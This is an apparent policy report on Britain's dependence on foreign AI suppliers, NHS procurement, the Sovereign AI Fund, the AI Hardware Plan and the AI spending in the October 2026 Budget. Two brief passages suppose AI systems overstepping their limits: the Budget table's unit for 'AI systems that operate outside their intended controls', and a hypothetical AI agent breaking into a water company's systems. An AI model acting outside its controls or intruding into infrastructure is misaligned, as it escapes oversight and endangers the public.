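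It is also unclear how much the NHS would lose by switching. NHS England admitted it could not establish whether the platform had caused the changes it reported at hospitals, according to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*. The government has acknowledged that some trusts already have more capable tools. An independent review led by Imperial College London should make this clearer, but its final report is due in 2029, probably too late to influence the choice of a successor.

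A defence contract shows that buyers can get more control over the systems they buy from a foreign supplier. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million deal with Google Cloud for a system isolated from the internet and Google's public cloud. Google could not easily switch it off from California, and the October outage in London would not necessarily have affected it. The ministry would still need Google for updates and, eventually, new equipment. Isolation also costs more and makes it harder to connect other systems, which would be a serious drawback for a platform meant to link hospitals.

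### How a small company loses the sale

Suppose a British company with 12 employees and annual revenue of £600,000 makes software that summarises patient records, and a hospital's doctors try it and like it. The company could still fail to win a contract for several reasons.

The hospital will probably buy through a framework agreement, a list of suppliers that have already accepted standard terms. The hospital then doesn't have to run a full competition, but it can usually consider only companies on the list. Computer Weekly reported that public bodies awarded 56% of their technology contracts between 2019 and 2024 through frameworks or similar lists. There were 395 live technology frameworks in June 2025, so finding the right one takes work. A company that misses the application period may have to wait years for the next one.

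A company that gets onto the list may still be too small for the contract. A hospital spending £2 million a year will worry about relying on a supplier with revenue of £600,000, and might ask for revenue of £4 million and insurance of £10 million. These demands protect patients if the supplier goes bankrupt or makes a costly mistake, but they favour companies that are already large.

The hospital will then want evidence that the company protects data properly, and getting the security certificates can take a start-up months of work. For more sensitive government jobs, employees need security clearance, which they can get only if an organisation with a reason to use them sponsors them. A company may therefore need a contract before its employees can get the clearance required to win one.

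The hospital may also have a cheaper option already. If it uses Microsoft's office software, it can add Microsoft's AI assistant under an existing agreement, without having to check a new supplier. McCluggage, who used to direct the government's IT strategy, argues in *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government’s real tech problem* that Microsoft's presence on every civil servant's desktop matters more than Palantir's. The argument is persuasive because a company that supplies the basic software has an advantage in selling everything added to it.

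The government's attempts to save money can strengthen large suppliers' advantage. It has negotiated agreements with them that treat the public sector as one customer and give it volume discounts. The 2025 review criticised departments for doing too little of this, and found that 12 departments had bought Google products through seven resellers and missed discounts of 10%. Pooling their orders would save taxpayers money, but it would make Google cheaper than a small rival that cannot match the discount. The government cannot get the largest discounts while also spreading its orders among many small firms.

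Finally, the new software must be enough of an improvement to justify transferring the hospital's records and retraining its staff. Councils have the same problem with children's social care systems. Three companies dominate that market, and councils keep each system for a median of ten years, even though the suppliers have little incentive to improve it.

The small company could work as a subcontractor for a bigger one. For instance, NHS England encourages other firms to build applications for the Palantir platform. That would bring in revenue, and perhaps a reference from a hospital, but the company would then depend on Palantir's Foundry software as well.

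### What ministers can change

The Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, removed some of these obstacles. Public bodies can no longer require bidders to hold insurance before winning a contract, or demand audited accounts from companies that don't legally need them. Their other conditions must be proportionate. The act also allows frameworks to last up to eight years if they reopen to new suppliers during that time. But a cautious hospital manager can still choose the familiar supplier, and the National Audit Office found that commercial teams often lack digital expertise.

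The act does not let ministers simply reserve large contracts for British companies. Britain belongs to the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, whose members, including the United States and the European Union, open many public contracts to one another's suppliers. The act therefore bars public bodies from discriminating against companies from other members on contracts the agreement covers. For most goods and services that central government buys, the agreement covers contracts worth about £135,000 or more.

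The Bennett School of Public Policy has suggested setting aside a growing share of AI procurement outside defence for UK-owned firms. Ministers could do this for small contracts, which might be enough to give a start-up its first customer. For a contract as large as Palantir's, they would need an exemption or a change to Britain's trade commitments. National security is one exemption, but it would be hard to apply to software for scheduling hip operations. Some research contracts are also exempt, which probably explains why the government's £100 million scheme pays British firms to develop products instead of buying them.

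These rules also help explain why Frith said foreign firms could bid to replace Palantir, and why he did not rule out Palantir itself. A public body can exclude a bidder for reasons such as serious misconduct or poor performance, but not because campaigners dislike its founders. Another health minister, Preet Kaur Gill, told MPs in June that the NHS could not base procurement on political preference (McDonald, 2026, *Minister insists ownership of patient data not being transferred to Palantir*).

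An advance purchase commitment could help a small company raise the money to finish a product. For example, the NHS could promise to buy 5,000 licences for any record-summarising software that passed a clinical trial, and the company could show that promise to investors. Above the threshold, the offer would have to be open to American companies too, but the British firm would at least know that a customer existed. Officials might describe the wrong product, however, or something better might appear before the winner delivers.

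Interoperability terms are the most useful change, because they make it easier to leave any supplier. A contract could require the supplier to use open data formats, publish the interfaces that other software needs to connect, and help rehearse a move to a rival. These terms would be compatible with the trade rules because they would apply to every supplier. They would reduce dependence even if an American company won the contract, though they would not guarantee British firms any sales, and suppliers might charge more for them.

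A public body has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Computer Weekly reported that £28.2 billion of technology contracts will expire during this Parliament. The Commons science committee wants departments to put this work out to competition again, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. This would give newcomers more chances, but departments would need to start early enough to avoid the NHS's problem with Palantir.

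### The cost of buying British

Even if the law allowed a strong preference for British companies, that preference would probably raise prices by reducing the number of bidders. If a hospital paid £1.2 million for a British system instead of £1 million for an equivalent American one, it would have £200,000 less to spend on patients. The extra expense might be reasonable only for a service that has no other backup.

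The British product might also be worse, and patients would suffer if it missed an important detail in their records. Hospital trials like those the science council proposed could reveal such faults before anyone signed a large contract.

Retaliation is harder to predict. The procurement agreement also lets British companies compete for public contracts abroad, and other countries could restrict that access if Britain broke its commitments. The United States could go further, as President Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. He might not carry out such a threat against Britain over hospital software, but restrictions on chips would hurt the same British AI firms that a preference is meant to help.

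## The plans and funds already in place

By the time Flagg complained that nothing joined the government's measures together, ministers had spent nearly two years assembling them. They had a general AI plan, a fund that buys shares in start-ups, and a plan for chips and supercomputers. These connect better than he suggested, at least for companies that design chips. But none would help a hospital or bank decide which foreign suppliers it can safely rely on.

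### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the action plan, which the UK government published on 13 January 2025. Most of his 50 recommendations concern data, skills, regulation and the use of AI in public services. Only the last comes under the heading "homegrown AI". Clifford wanted Britain to have "national champions at critical layers of the AI stack", and he doubted that private investors alone would pay for a challenger to the leading companies. He therefore recommended a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that could invest in companies and offer them computing power, data and help with recruitment. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how companies govern advanced AI. He left the unit to decide which areas of research mattered most.

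Clifford wanted Britain to use three kinds of computing power rather than aim for self-sufficiency. The public sector would own or allocate "sovereign" machines, private companies would run "domestic" machines in Britain, and agreements with friendly countries would give Britain use of "international" machines. He expected the sovereign share to be the smallest, and wanted it for research and for keeping critical services going during a disruption. An American company's data centre in Britain would count as domestic, even though American law could still apply to it.

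For the public share, Clifford recommended expanding the AI Research Resource, the network of supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI, at least twentyfold by 2030. He noted that developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and he thought similar growth was likely by 2029. A twentyfold expansion is small by comparison. It would give researchers and start-ups far more computing power than they had, but a British rival to OpenAI would still have to find most of what it needed elsewhere.

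In a January 2026 progress report, the UK government said it had met 38 of the 50 actions. It had switched on Isambard-AI in July 2025, committed £2 billion to the twentyfold expansion, and confirmed it would make the Cambridge supercomputing site six times as powerful. Cambridge launched the resulting machine, Zenith, in June. According to Hazell, Dell built it with AMD chips, so both main suppliers were American.

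The count of 38 doesn't show how much domestic capability Britain has gained, because the government can complete an action by setting something up. The Sovereign AI Unit, for example, existed by January but had not yet launched its main fund. It had given computing time to researchers and start-ups, supported a fellowship for scientists, and put £8 million into OpenBind, a project that is building a dataset for drug discovery.

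### How the Sovereign AI Fund invests

The fund opened on 16 April 2026 with up to £500 million. Its chair is James Wise of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, and professional investors choose the companies it invests in, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. It works much like a private venture fund, buying small stakes in young companies in the hope that a few become very valuable. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed* (2026) put its usual investment at £5 million to £10 million, either leading a funding round or joining another investor's.

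On its website, the UK Sovereign AI Fund lists five priorities: computing infrastructure, foundation models, health, scientific discovery, and AI testing. Health and science are sensible investments, but they have little to do with Britain's dependence on foreign technology. A company that discovers better drugs could make Britain richer without making its hospitals less reliant on American cloud services.

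For some start-ups, the free computing time and visas may matter more than the money. Each company can get up to a million hours on the AI chips in public supercomputers, enough to run 1,000 chips for about six weeks. The government also pays for up to ten visas per company and promises decisions within one working day. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Sovereign AI Fund promises fast-tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026), estimated the visa saving at £3,000 to £14,000 per person. A company competing with an American rival to hire a researcher will probably care more about the speed of the decision than the saving.

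Companies also get help with regulators, public data and bidding for government contracts. Separately, the fund offered grants of $1.3 million to $12 million in the spring for valuable datasets and automated laboratories. It planned a larger programme of up to $215 million for later in the year, subject to approval, according to *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, from the US government's International Trade Administration.

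The fund has invested in three companies that work on AI hardware. Callosum, the first, develops systems that let a model run across several types of chip. OLIX and Fractile design chips for inference, which means running a trained model. The fund has also invested in Ineffable Intelligence, and in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines (Global Government Forum, *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*, 2026). In November it added Potential Sciences, which applies AI to chemistry (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026), and Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for testing military AI.

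By 30 July, five companies had received investment and six more had received other support, such as computing time, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. The fund's total spending is harder to establish. Wraight (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*, reported that the government did not disclose its contribution to Agon's $70 million round. Ministers tend to announce the size of the whole round, most of which may be other investors' money. If the first five investments were of the usual size, they totalled £25 million to £50 million, at most a tenth of the fund. That would be a reasonable pace for three and a half months, and the Budget later added more money.

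### Whether the companies must stay British

The government has announced no condition requiring these companies to stay in the UK. It describes them as "firmly anchored in the UK", but a company can meet that description by having its founders, leadership, headquarters or a large part of its workforce there. A company with its founders in London and most of its engineers in California could qualify. The investment contracts may contain stricter terms, but this seems unlikely because the fund advertises "market terms" and private investors rarely object to a profitable sale abroad.

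The fund's stakes are also too small to give it much control. Fractile's November round valued the company at more than £5 billion, according to *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (Cabinet Office, 2026), so £10 million would buy about 0.2% of it. The same sum would buy roughly 3% of Agon, which was worth $450 million according to *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). A shareholder that small cannot normally stop the others from selling.

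When the fund opened, it gave six start-ups computing time and obtained a right of first refusal on future investments in some of them, according to the government's launch announcement. That right gives the fund a chance to buy shares later, but it doesn't stop anyone from moving the company abroad.

Ministers have a stronger power outside the fund. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which covers AI and advanced chips, they can block a takeover that threatens national security. They could use this power if an American company tried to buy Fractile, but it would be much less useful if Fractile stayed independent and gradually hired its new engineers in California.

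A strict rule against leaving might do more harm than good. Founders who can raise hundreds of millions of pounds privately would probably turn down £10 million that came with a restriction on selling their company. The fund has also accepted foreign ownership from the start. Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded Isomorphic Labs, and Alphabet's investment arm CapitalG joined the Fractile round. So the fund can help build AI expertise in Britain, but it cannot do much to keep the companies British-owned.

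### The complaint that government is too cautious

On 21 October 2026, a week before the Budget, the Commons Public Accounts Committee called UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, "far too cautious" about taking stakes in the businesses it supports. The committee found that, relative to their research funding, British universities produce more spin-off companies and patents than American universities, but that the spin-offs struggle to raise enough money to grow. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said taxpayers who paid for an invention should get a fair return if it succeeded (Koopman, 2026, *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog*). He also wanted UKRI to protect more inventions, so that foreign competitors could not copy them and beat the British companies that developed them.

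The Sovereign AI Fund already takes stakes in companies, and the criticism was not aimed at it. But UKRI's budget for the current spending period is £38.6 billion, about 77 times the fund's initial limit. Small UKRI stakes in even a few of the AI companies that grow out of its research could eventually matter more than the fund. UKRI has some reason for caution, though, because each stake would bring paperwork and might put off private investors.

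Ministers normally reply formally to the committee's reports within about two months, which would mean by late December. Narayan has already come close to agreeing with the committee. When he announced the Fractile investment in November, he said Britain had produced some of the world's best scientific ideas, only to see others build much of the technology and wealth elsewhere.

The Sovereign AI Fund has faced a similar complaint, that its investments are too small when American AI companies raise billions at a time. Wise replied that the fund's money could change the course of a company, and that the fund would introduce founders to bigger investors when they needed more. This is a fair defence of investing in a company with ten employees and a prototype, but a weaker one for Fractile, whose last round was about the size of the entire fund and would probably have gone ahead without the fund's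 money.

### What the hardware plan's £1.1 billion buys

The UK government published the AI Hardware Plan on 8 June 2026 and valued it at more than £1.1 billion. About two-thirds of that is for one supercomputer.

| Part of the plan | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | £750 million | A new machine for the AI Research Resource, including £400 million of specialised chips |
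| Venture fund | Up to £150 million | An investment by the state-owned British Business Bank in a fund for hardware companies |
| Innovation | £120 million | Grants, prototypes and a laboratory where companies can test their chips |
| Skills | £80 million | Student bursaries, doctoral training and work with schools |
| Hardware security | £18 million | Research into chips that are harder to attack |

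The £400 million commitment to buy chips is part of the £750 million. *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (Reuters, 2026) described the plan as building on that commitment, which could suggest that the two sums are separate. The total does not include the Sovereign AI Fund's £500 million, although the fund will also invest in hardware companies.

Some of the plan's £1.1 billion was not new money. Ministers had already promised £100 million for chip purchases in 2025, and the plan raised this to £150 million. The largest part of the skills money, £48 million, is the total for an existing programme after its expansion, so the new money is less than that. The supercomputer is new, but it may be funded from the more than £1 billion ministers had already committed to the AI Research Resource, since the machine is for that network. Most of the £1.1 billion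 may therefore not be additional.

Edinburgh is also getting a £750 million supercomputer. Hazell explains that this is a separate project, despite the matching price, and will replace an older national machine.

The skills money looks small beside the shortage it is meant to fix. The government expects Britain to be short of 10,400 semiconductor workers by 2030, with the worst shortages in chip design. It will raise the number of undergraduate bursaries from 300 to 500 a year and give extra support to 500 doctoral students. The plan also relies on apprenticeships and recruitment from abroad, but would need a great deal of both to fill the gap.

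Ministers used an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product once it works well enough. The £150 million will go on inference chips that reach a performance standard, and another £250 million on other specialised hardware. Sifted, in *UK announces new £1.1bn bet on AI infrastructure*, reported that the £150 million would buy chips "from startups and British companies". The government called the purchases an "opportunity" for hardware companies, "including the strong pipeline of UK firms", but did not promise to buy British chips, so the money could go to an American start-up.

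Britain's trade commitments probably explain some of this vagueness. If a British company like OLIX won, a factory abroad would almost certainly have to make its most advanced chips. Britain would gain a designer that other countries might come to need but would still depend on foreign manufacturers.

Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investor, will lead the new venture fund from a new office in Britain. Few British investors have much experience with chip companies, so this may well be the best choice. But it is another sign that ministers cared more about where companies do their work than about who profits from it.

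### Kendall's speech on control and leverage

Kendall had promised the hardware plan on 28 April, in the same speech in which she defined AI sovereignty. The speech was the fullest account any minister had given of why Britain should support its own AI industry. Kendall argued that Britain needed "greater control and greater leverage" over the issues that mattered most, and could get them by becoming an "indispensable partner" to other countries.

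She proposed that Britain give more support to its own AI companies, especially where they were already strong, and work more closely with other "middle powers", such as Canada, Japan and Germany. These countries could invest jointly in parts of the AI industry and cooperate on security. Her examples of existing cooperation were fairly small, such as a £6 million quantum project with Germany.

PoliticsHome said the speech signalled a step change. The emphasis did change, as ministers had previously talked more about attracting American investment. But Clifford had called for British champions 15 months earlier, and Kendall borrowed his phrase about making AI instead of taking it.

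Her argument about leverage makes sense for chips. If American data centres relied on a processor that only a Cambridge or Bristol company could design, an American government would have a reason to hesitate before cutting Britain off. Arm may already provide some of this leverage, though its Japanese ownership complicates this. For newer companies, it depends on commercial success that is years away. Kendall also counted the AI Security Institute among Britain's strengths, but the institute's reputation did not stop Anthropic from releasing Mythos 5.1 five months later without letting it test the model.

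Kendall's speech is better understood as the case for a strategy than as the missing strategy itself. Its most developed part is the hardware plan. She said Britain should reduce its "over dependencies" but did not name one, so a department could not have used the speech to decide which contracts to change. She also said that 5% of the global AI chip market would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue, but she did not make this a target or explain how Britain would reach it.

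### Where the three measures connect

The measures for chips are connected, contrary to Flagg's claim that nothing joins the measures together. Callosum, which received the fund's first investment, makes systems that help different types of chip work together. The government wants to build its new supercomputer from different types of chip, and that machine will count towards the twentyfold expansion in the action plan. A chip designer can now get investment from the fund, test its product in a public laboratory, sell it to a public supercomputer and apply for export finance, with each step preparing the company for the next.

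Kendall admitted that this was new. In her foreword to the hardware plan, she described the government's earlier semiconductor work as "individually strong but fragmented". Hazell, writing for the University of Bristol, thought the government's spending finally looked like a long-term plan "rather than a string of one-off bets". The university hosts Isambard-AI and so benefits from the spending, but Hazell's description is fair for hardware.

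Flagg has a much better case outside hardware. A company that makes hospital software can get investment and advice on bidding, but it has no ready public buyer, whereas hardware companies can sell to a public supercomputer project. The three measures also offer little to a bank that needs a second cloud provider. The hardware plan mentions a multibillion-pound National Cloud Infrastructure Programme, through which public bodies will buy cloud services, but presents it mainly as a chance for British chip companies to find customers.

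### Whether they add up to a strategy

By October 2026, the government had parts of all five things a national strategy should at least have: a goal, somebody responsible for reaching it, an order of priority, a budget and a way to tell whether it is working.

| What a strategy needs | What the government had | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| A stated goal | Several, which pointed in different directions | Partly |
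| An accountable owner | An AI minister in two departments and a new taskforce | Partly |
| Priorities between layers | A clear preference for chips and computing power | For investment, but not for reducing dependence |
| A budget | Large sums in separate programmes, some of them overlapping | Yes, but not a single one |
| Measures of success | A target for public computing power | Not for dependence |

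Kendall alone gave three versions of the goal in six months. In December 2025 the Commons science committee asked her to define sovereign AI capability, assess how much Britain had and explain how to measure it. Kendall (2025) replied that sovereign capability meant having what the country needed "to become a global leader in AI". In April she talked about dependence and resilience. In June she said in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* that sovereignty was "about building the best as well as using the best".

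Global leadership and resilience are compatible goals, but they would lead ministers to spend money differently. The best investment for leadership may be a chip designer that sells everything it makes to America, while the best for resilience may be a project to help 50 hospitals test a second supplier. The government has put much more effort into investing for leadership.

Narayan comes closest to having overall responsibility. He is the first AI minister to attend Cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*), which should help him get other departments to cooperate. But the UK government gave the job of driving "overall strategy on AI" to the new AI Taskforce, which he leads and Lord Vallance chairs. Narayan also handles chips and the fund in the business department, where he works under the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. Because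 responsibility is split, each of the three could reasonably say that someone else was in charge if Britain is just as dependent in 2030.

Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that experts were divided over the changes, which he thought had scattered technology policy across government. Onwurah, the science committee's chair, worried that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026). The government's website now labels the hardware plan as published by the Starmer government. Burnham's ministers have kept investing in chip companies, so they have not abandoned the plan, but they may feel less bound by its details because they did not write it.

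Under the hardware plan, Britain will not try to copy every part of the global supply chain, and the fund's first priority is computing power. Nobody has published a list of which foreign services Britain could safely keep using and which it needs an alternative for. The Council for Science and Technology recommended making such a map in July, which suggests that ministers did not already have one.

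The funding is real, but the total is uncertain. The £500 million fund, the £2 billion for computing power and the £1.1 billion hardware plan come to £3.6 billion. If the new £750 million supercomputer comes out of the £2 billion, the total falls to less than £2.9 billion. The sums also cover different periods, so they cannot be compared directly with the £4 billion a year that Cosine and its fellow signatories wanted.

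The plans are weakest on measurement. When the committee asked for a measure of sovereign capability, Kendall replied with a list of spending and appointments. Yet in the same letter she said that every action in the government's wider plan for digital technology had "a single accountable owner bound by metrics and headline targets". Her department could therefore have set up the same kind of accountability for sovereignty.

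The twentyfold target is useful because anyone can check in 2030 whether the government has met it. But Britain could meet it with American chips and still have hospitals that stop working when an American supplier withdraws. A better measure would be the number of critical services that have switched to a backup supplier in a rehearsal and kept running. Collecting that figure would cost very little compared with a supercomputer, and it would let Narayan and the public see whether Britain was becoming less dependent.

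## What the Budget of 28 October 2026 paid for

Healey's first Budget put roughly £700 million into AI, but it did not contain the national strategy UKAI had asked for. About 70% of the money with a named purpose is for protection against threats such as cyber-attacks and outbreaks of disease, and about 20% is for building up British AI companies and skills. According to Koopman, Healey told MPs that AI was the clearest example of something the state needed to be involved in, and he described his approach as one of security and sovereignty.

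AI was a fairly small part of the Budget. The Treasury's Budget-day summary led with help for families and businesses facing higher costs, particularly for energy.

### The package line by line

HM Treasury announced most of the AI money on 24 October. The individual sums add up to £621 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). On Budget day Healey announced another £64 million for two security programmes, bringing the total to £685 million.

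| Programme | Amount | What it pays for | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A £100 million laboratory, and £65 million for disease monitoring, vaccines and treatments | Protection |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards | Protection |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | Protection |
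| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defence by AI agents, including a £25 million challenge fund for British innovators | Protection |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting and responding to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls | Protection |
| Public-service cyber security | £24 million | Better defences for hospitals, schools and councils | Protection |
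| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | More investment in British AI companies | British supply |
| R&D Procurement Scheme | £60 million | Paying companies to develop products for public services | British supply |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18 million | Chip design skills | British supply |
| Local AI partnerships | £30 million | Help for local businesses and AI skills for workers | Doubtful |
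| AI Economics Institute | £23 million | Research into AI's effects on growth, jobs and living standards | Doubtful |
| AI Challenge Prize | £15 million | A prize that will initially focus on health | Doubtful |

EconoTimes gives a period for only one of these sums, the £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute. If the whole package also lasted three years, it would come to about £228 million a year, less than 6% of the £4 billion a year that Cosine and its fellow signatories wanted. Even if the government spent it all in one year, the total would be only 17% of that £4 billion.

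Koopman put the package at "more than £700m", at least £15 million above the total in the table. Two items without a clear total may explain the gap. The Treasury promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs and industry, but did not explain how this relates to the institute's £23 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026). It also promised an AI cyber security centre in Manchester, under the National Cyber Security Centre, but gave no sum. The Treasury said it would also invest in chip design in Edinburgh, and the only chip design money it itemised is the £18 million for the academy.

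Ingham (2026) reported in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* that the £30 million for local partnerships will go through mayoral strategic authorities, which are groups of councils that usually have an elected mayor.

### What the security money does for sovereignty

The Treasury said the package "cuts UK dependence on other countries", but most of the security money won't do that directly. Better cyber defences may keep a hospital's records system running when criminals attack it. They won't help if an American supplier withdraws the AI model that summarises those records.

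The £24 million for public services is also small for the number of institutions it has to cover. Britain has more than 30,000 schools, so the money would come to less than £800 each even if hospitals and councils got none of it. It will presumably go to shared services or to the institutions with the weakest defences.

The new vulnerability centre could do more for sovereignty if ministers widened its job. It will look for cyber weaknesses across critical infrastructure, and its staff could also record how many hospitals or power companies rely on the same cloud provider. That would supply part of the map the Council for Science and Technology recommended in July. The centre will also need good AI tools, and American companies make the leading ones. British banks spent months trying to get access to Mythos for the same kind of work.

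More money should help the AI Security Institute understand the models it tests, but it doesn't give the institute the power to make companies submit them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, and the institute could not have required it to, even with another £120 million.

### What British companies get

The extra £60 million raises the Sovereign AI Fund's limit by 12%, to £560 million. At the fund's usual £5 million to £10 million per investment, that pays for six to twelve more. The fund will also start investing in physical and industrial AI, including robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing. These industries are promising, but investing in them doesn't give a bank another cloud provider. Counting all the fund's money as British supply would also overstate that supply, since Darling (2026) reported in *Who owns the future?* that more than a third of the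 companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund were American-owned.

The R&D Procurement Scheme does more to address UKAI's complaint in March that British firms could not find customers. Under the scheme, the government acts as an early buyer of products that are past early research but not yet proven with a customer (*£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). If the £60 million comes on top of the £100 million already announced, the scheme has grown by 60%.

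The £18 million for chip design skills is useful but small. It adds less than a quarter to the hardware plan's £80 million for skills, which was already small compared with the expected shortage of workers. Some of the people trained with it will probably work for Arm or for American companies with offices in Britain, which would still strengthen British expertise but not increase British ownership of chip companies.

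### How the doubtful cases change the totals

The Budget gives £479 million to measures mainly meant for protection and £138 million to those mainly meant for British supply. The other £68 million does not fit clearly into either category. A company could win the health prize with a product that runs on an American model. The local partnerships may increase dependence, because a bakery in Leeds that learns to use AI will probably subscribe to an American service. Ministers still have a good reason to fund this work. The Treasury cited estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. Most of that gain would come from using AI, regardless of who makes it.

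Some of the security money will also reach British companies, most clearly through the £25 million challenge fund inside the Cyber Shield. One of the procurement scheme's competitions is for testing the security of AI agents, so some of the scheme's £60 million could also count as protection.

| How the money is sorted | Protection | British supply | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| By each programme's main purpose | £479 million | £138 million | £68 million |
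| Procurement scheme moved to protection | £539 million | £78 million | £68 million |
| Challenge fund, health prize and local partnerships moved to supply | £454 million | £208 million | £23 million |
| The same, with the biosecurity laboratory also moved to supply | £354 million | £308 million | £23 million |

Protection gets more money than supply in every version. The last row uses a loose definition of supply, since it counts the laboratory, a research organisation that will depend heavily on American models. Reversing the result would also require counting the AI Security Institute as a supplier, though it doesn't sell AI to anyone.

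The £700 million total greatly overstates how much the Budget did about the danger UKAI described. The security spending is still defensible, because a government can reasonably think a cyber-attack is more likely than an American cut-off, and the evidence so far supports that view.

### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit that looks for early signs of dangerous outbreaks and helps to develop vaccines and treatments. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are giving credits and access to models rather than cash.

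OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and credits (prepaid use of its AI), with access to its most capable relevant models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. If the companies value the credits at the prices they charge customers, their contributions cost them less than £200 million. The laboratory can't use the credits to pay scientists or buy a rival's products.

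In HM Treasury's announcement, Narayan warned only against relying "entirely" on overseas technology. This arrangement is consistent with that warning, but two American companies will provide up to two-thirds of the laboratory's £300 million in initial backing.

Suppose the laboratory builds a system that reads test results from hospitals and warns officials about unusual infections. Its engineers use Claude, Anthropic's model, because the credits make it free. They write instructions that suit Claude and spend a year checking its answers. When the credits run out, the laboratory has to start paying or repeat much of that work with another model. If the American government issued another order like the one in June, the system could stop working the same evening, possibly during an outbreak.

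Having OpenAI as a second supplier would help if Anthropic raised its prices, but not if an American order covered both companies. Google DeepMind, the laboratory's third big AI partner, has an American owner and has said only that it "will look to provide" access to its models. Basecamp Research, a London company, will contribute models designed for biology. These may replace the American models for some scientific work, but probably not for all of the general work, such as reading reports and writing code.

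The best defence of the credits is that refusing them would not create a British alternative. The laboratory would probably want the same American models and would have to pay for them out of its £100 million, leaving less for scientists and equipment. The research may also produce benefits, such as vaccines, that last long after the credits have gone, even if the AI company changes its terms.

The credits deepen dependence somewhat, mainly because they make alternatives look expensive. A manager who can use Claude for free will find it hard to justify paying engineers to run an open-weight model. The laboratory's drug researchers could tolerate a few weeks without their usual model, but outbreak warnings could not wait, so the warning system should have a tested backup on machines in Britain. The backup would use only a small part of the public money.

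The gifts may also affect how ministers treat the companies. The AI Security Institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one peer has asked for a legal power to delay launches in Britain. Ministers may be slower to seek such a power over companies supporting a prominent government project. There is no evidence that this has happened, but publishing the terms of the agreements would make that easier to judge.

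### Whether the Budget contained UKAI's strategy

The Treasury's "ambitious plan for AI" was mainly a list of things to fund and their budgets, with the broad aim of greater British control over AI. It included no assessment of which foreign services Britain could safely rely on, no single official in charge of reducing the riskier kinds of dependence, and no way of measuring progress.

The package strengthened Flagg's complaint about fragmentation in one respect, because it will create at least five new bodies: the biosecurity laboratory, the vulnerability centre, the agentic security unit, the chip academy and the Manchester centre. Several will work on cyber security alongside the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute. If an AI agent broke into a water company's systems, it isn't obvious which body would lead the response. Officials may well have agreed this among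 themselves, but the water company would also need to know.

The Budget also included a Data Centre Covenant, which sets tests that strategic data centres must pass to qualify for extra government help. The covenant gives ministers clearer rules for one layer of the AI stack, but does not connect that layer to the models and services that hospitals and banks use.

### What Healey could afford

Healey had little money to spare. Since the spring, the war in the Middle East had raised the government's expected debt interest by an average of £14 billion a year, according to the Treasury's Budget document. One year of that extra interest was about 20 times the cost of the whole AI package. Healey had also ruled out broad tax rises and cuts to public services.

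Healey had to follow two fiscal rules, which he set out in *Budget 2026 speech* (Healey, 2026). The stability rule requires tax receipts to cover day-to-day spending. The investment rule requires government debt to be falling as a share of the economy. He expected to meet the stability rule with £15 billion to spare in 2029–30 and the investment rule with £24 billion.

How much of the £15 billion a large AI programme would use up depends on what it buys. Salaries and cloud subscriptions are day-to-day spending, so spending £4 billion a year on them would take more than a quarter of it. The government can borrow to build a supercomputer without breaking the stability rule, but the borrowing adds to debt. The investment rule's measure of debt subtracts financial assets, so if the Sovereign AI Fund pays £10 million for shares worth £10 million, the measure hardly changes unless the shares lose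 value. The rules therefore left Healey more room to expand the fund than to pay for AI in every hospital, although he would still have had to borrow the cash at high interest rates.

The fiscal limits are a good reason for not promising £20 billion, but not for lacking a strategy, because a map of Britain's dependence and an official to coordinate investment would cost very little. Lack of time is a better excuse, since Burnham had been Prime Minister for 100 days and had abolished the department that used to run most AI policy. But ministers had received the science council's advice in July, and they could at least have given a date for a plan.

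### How the industry reacted

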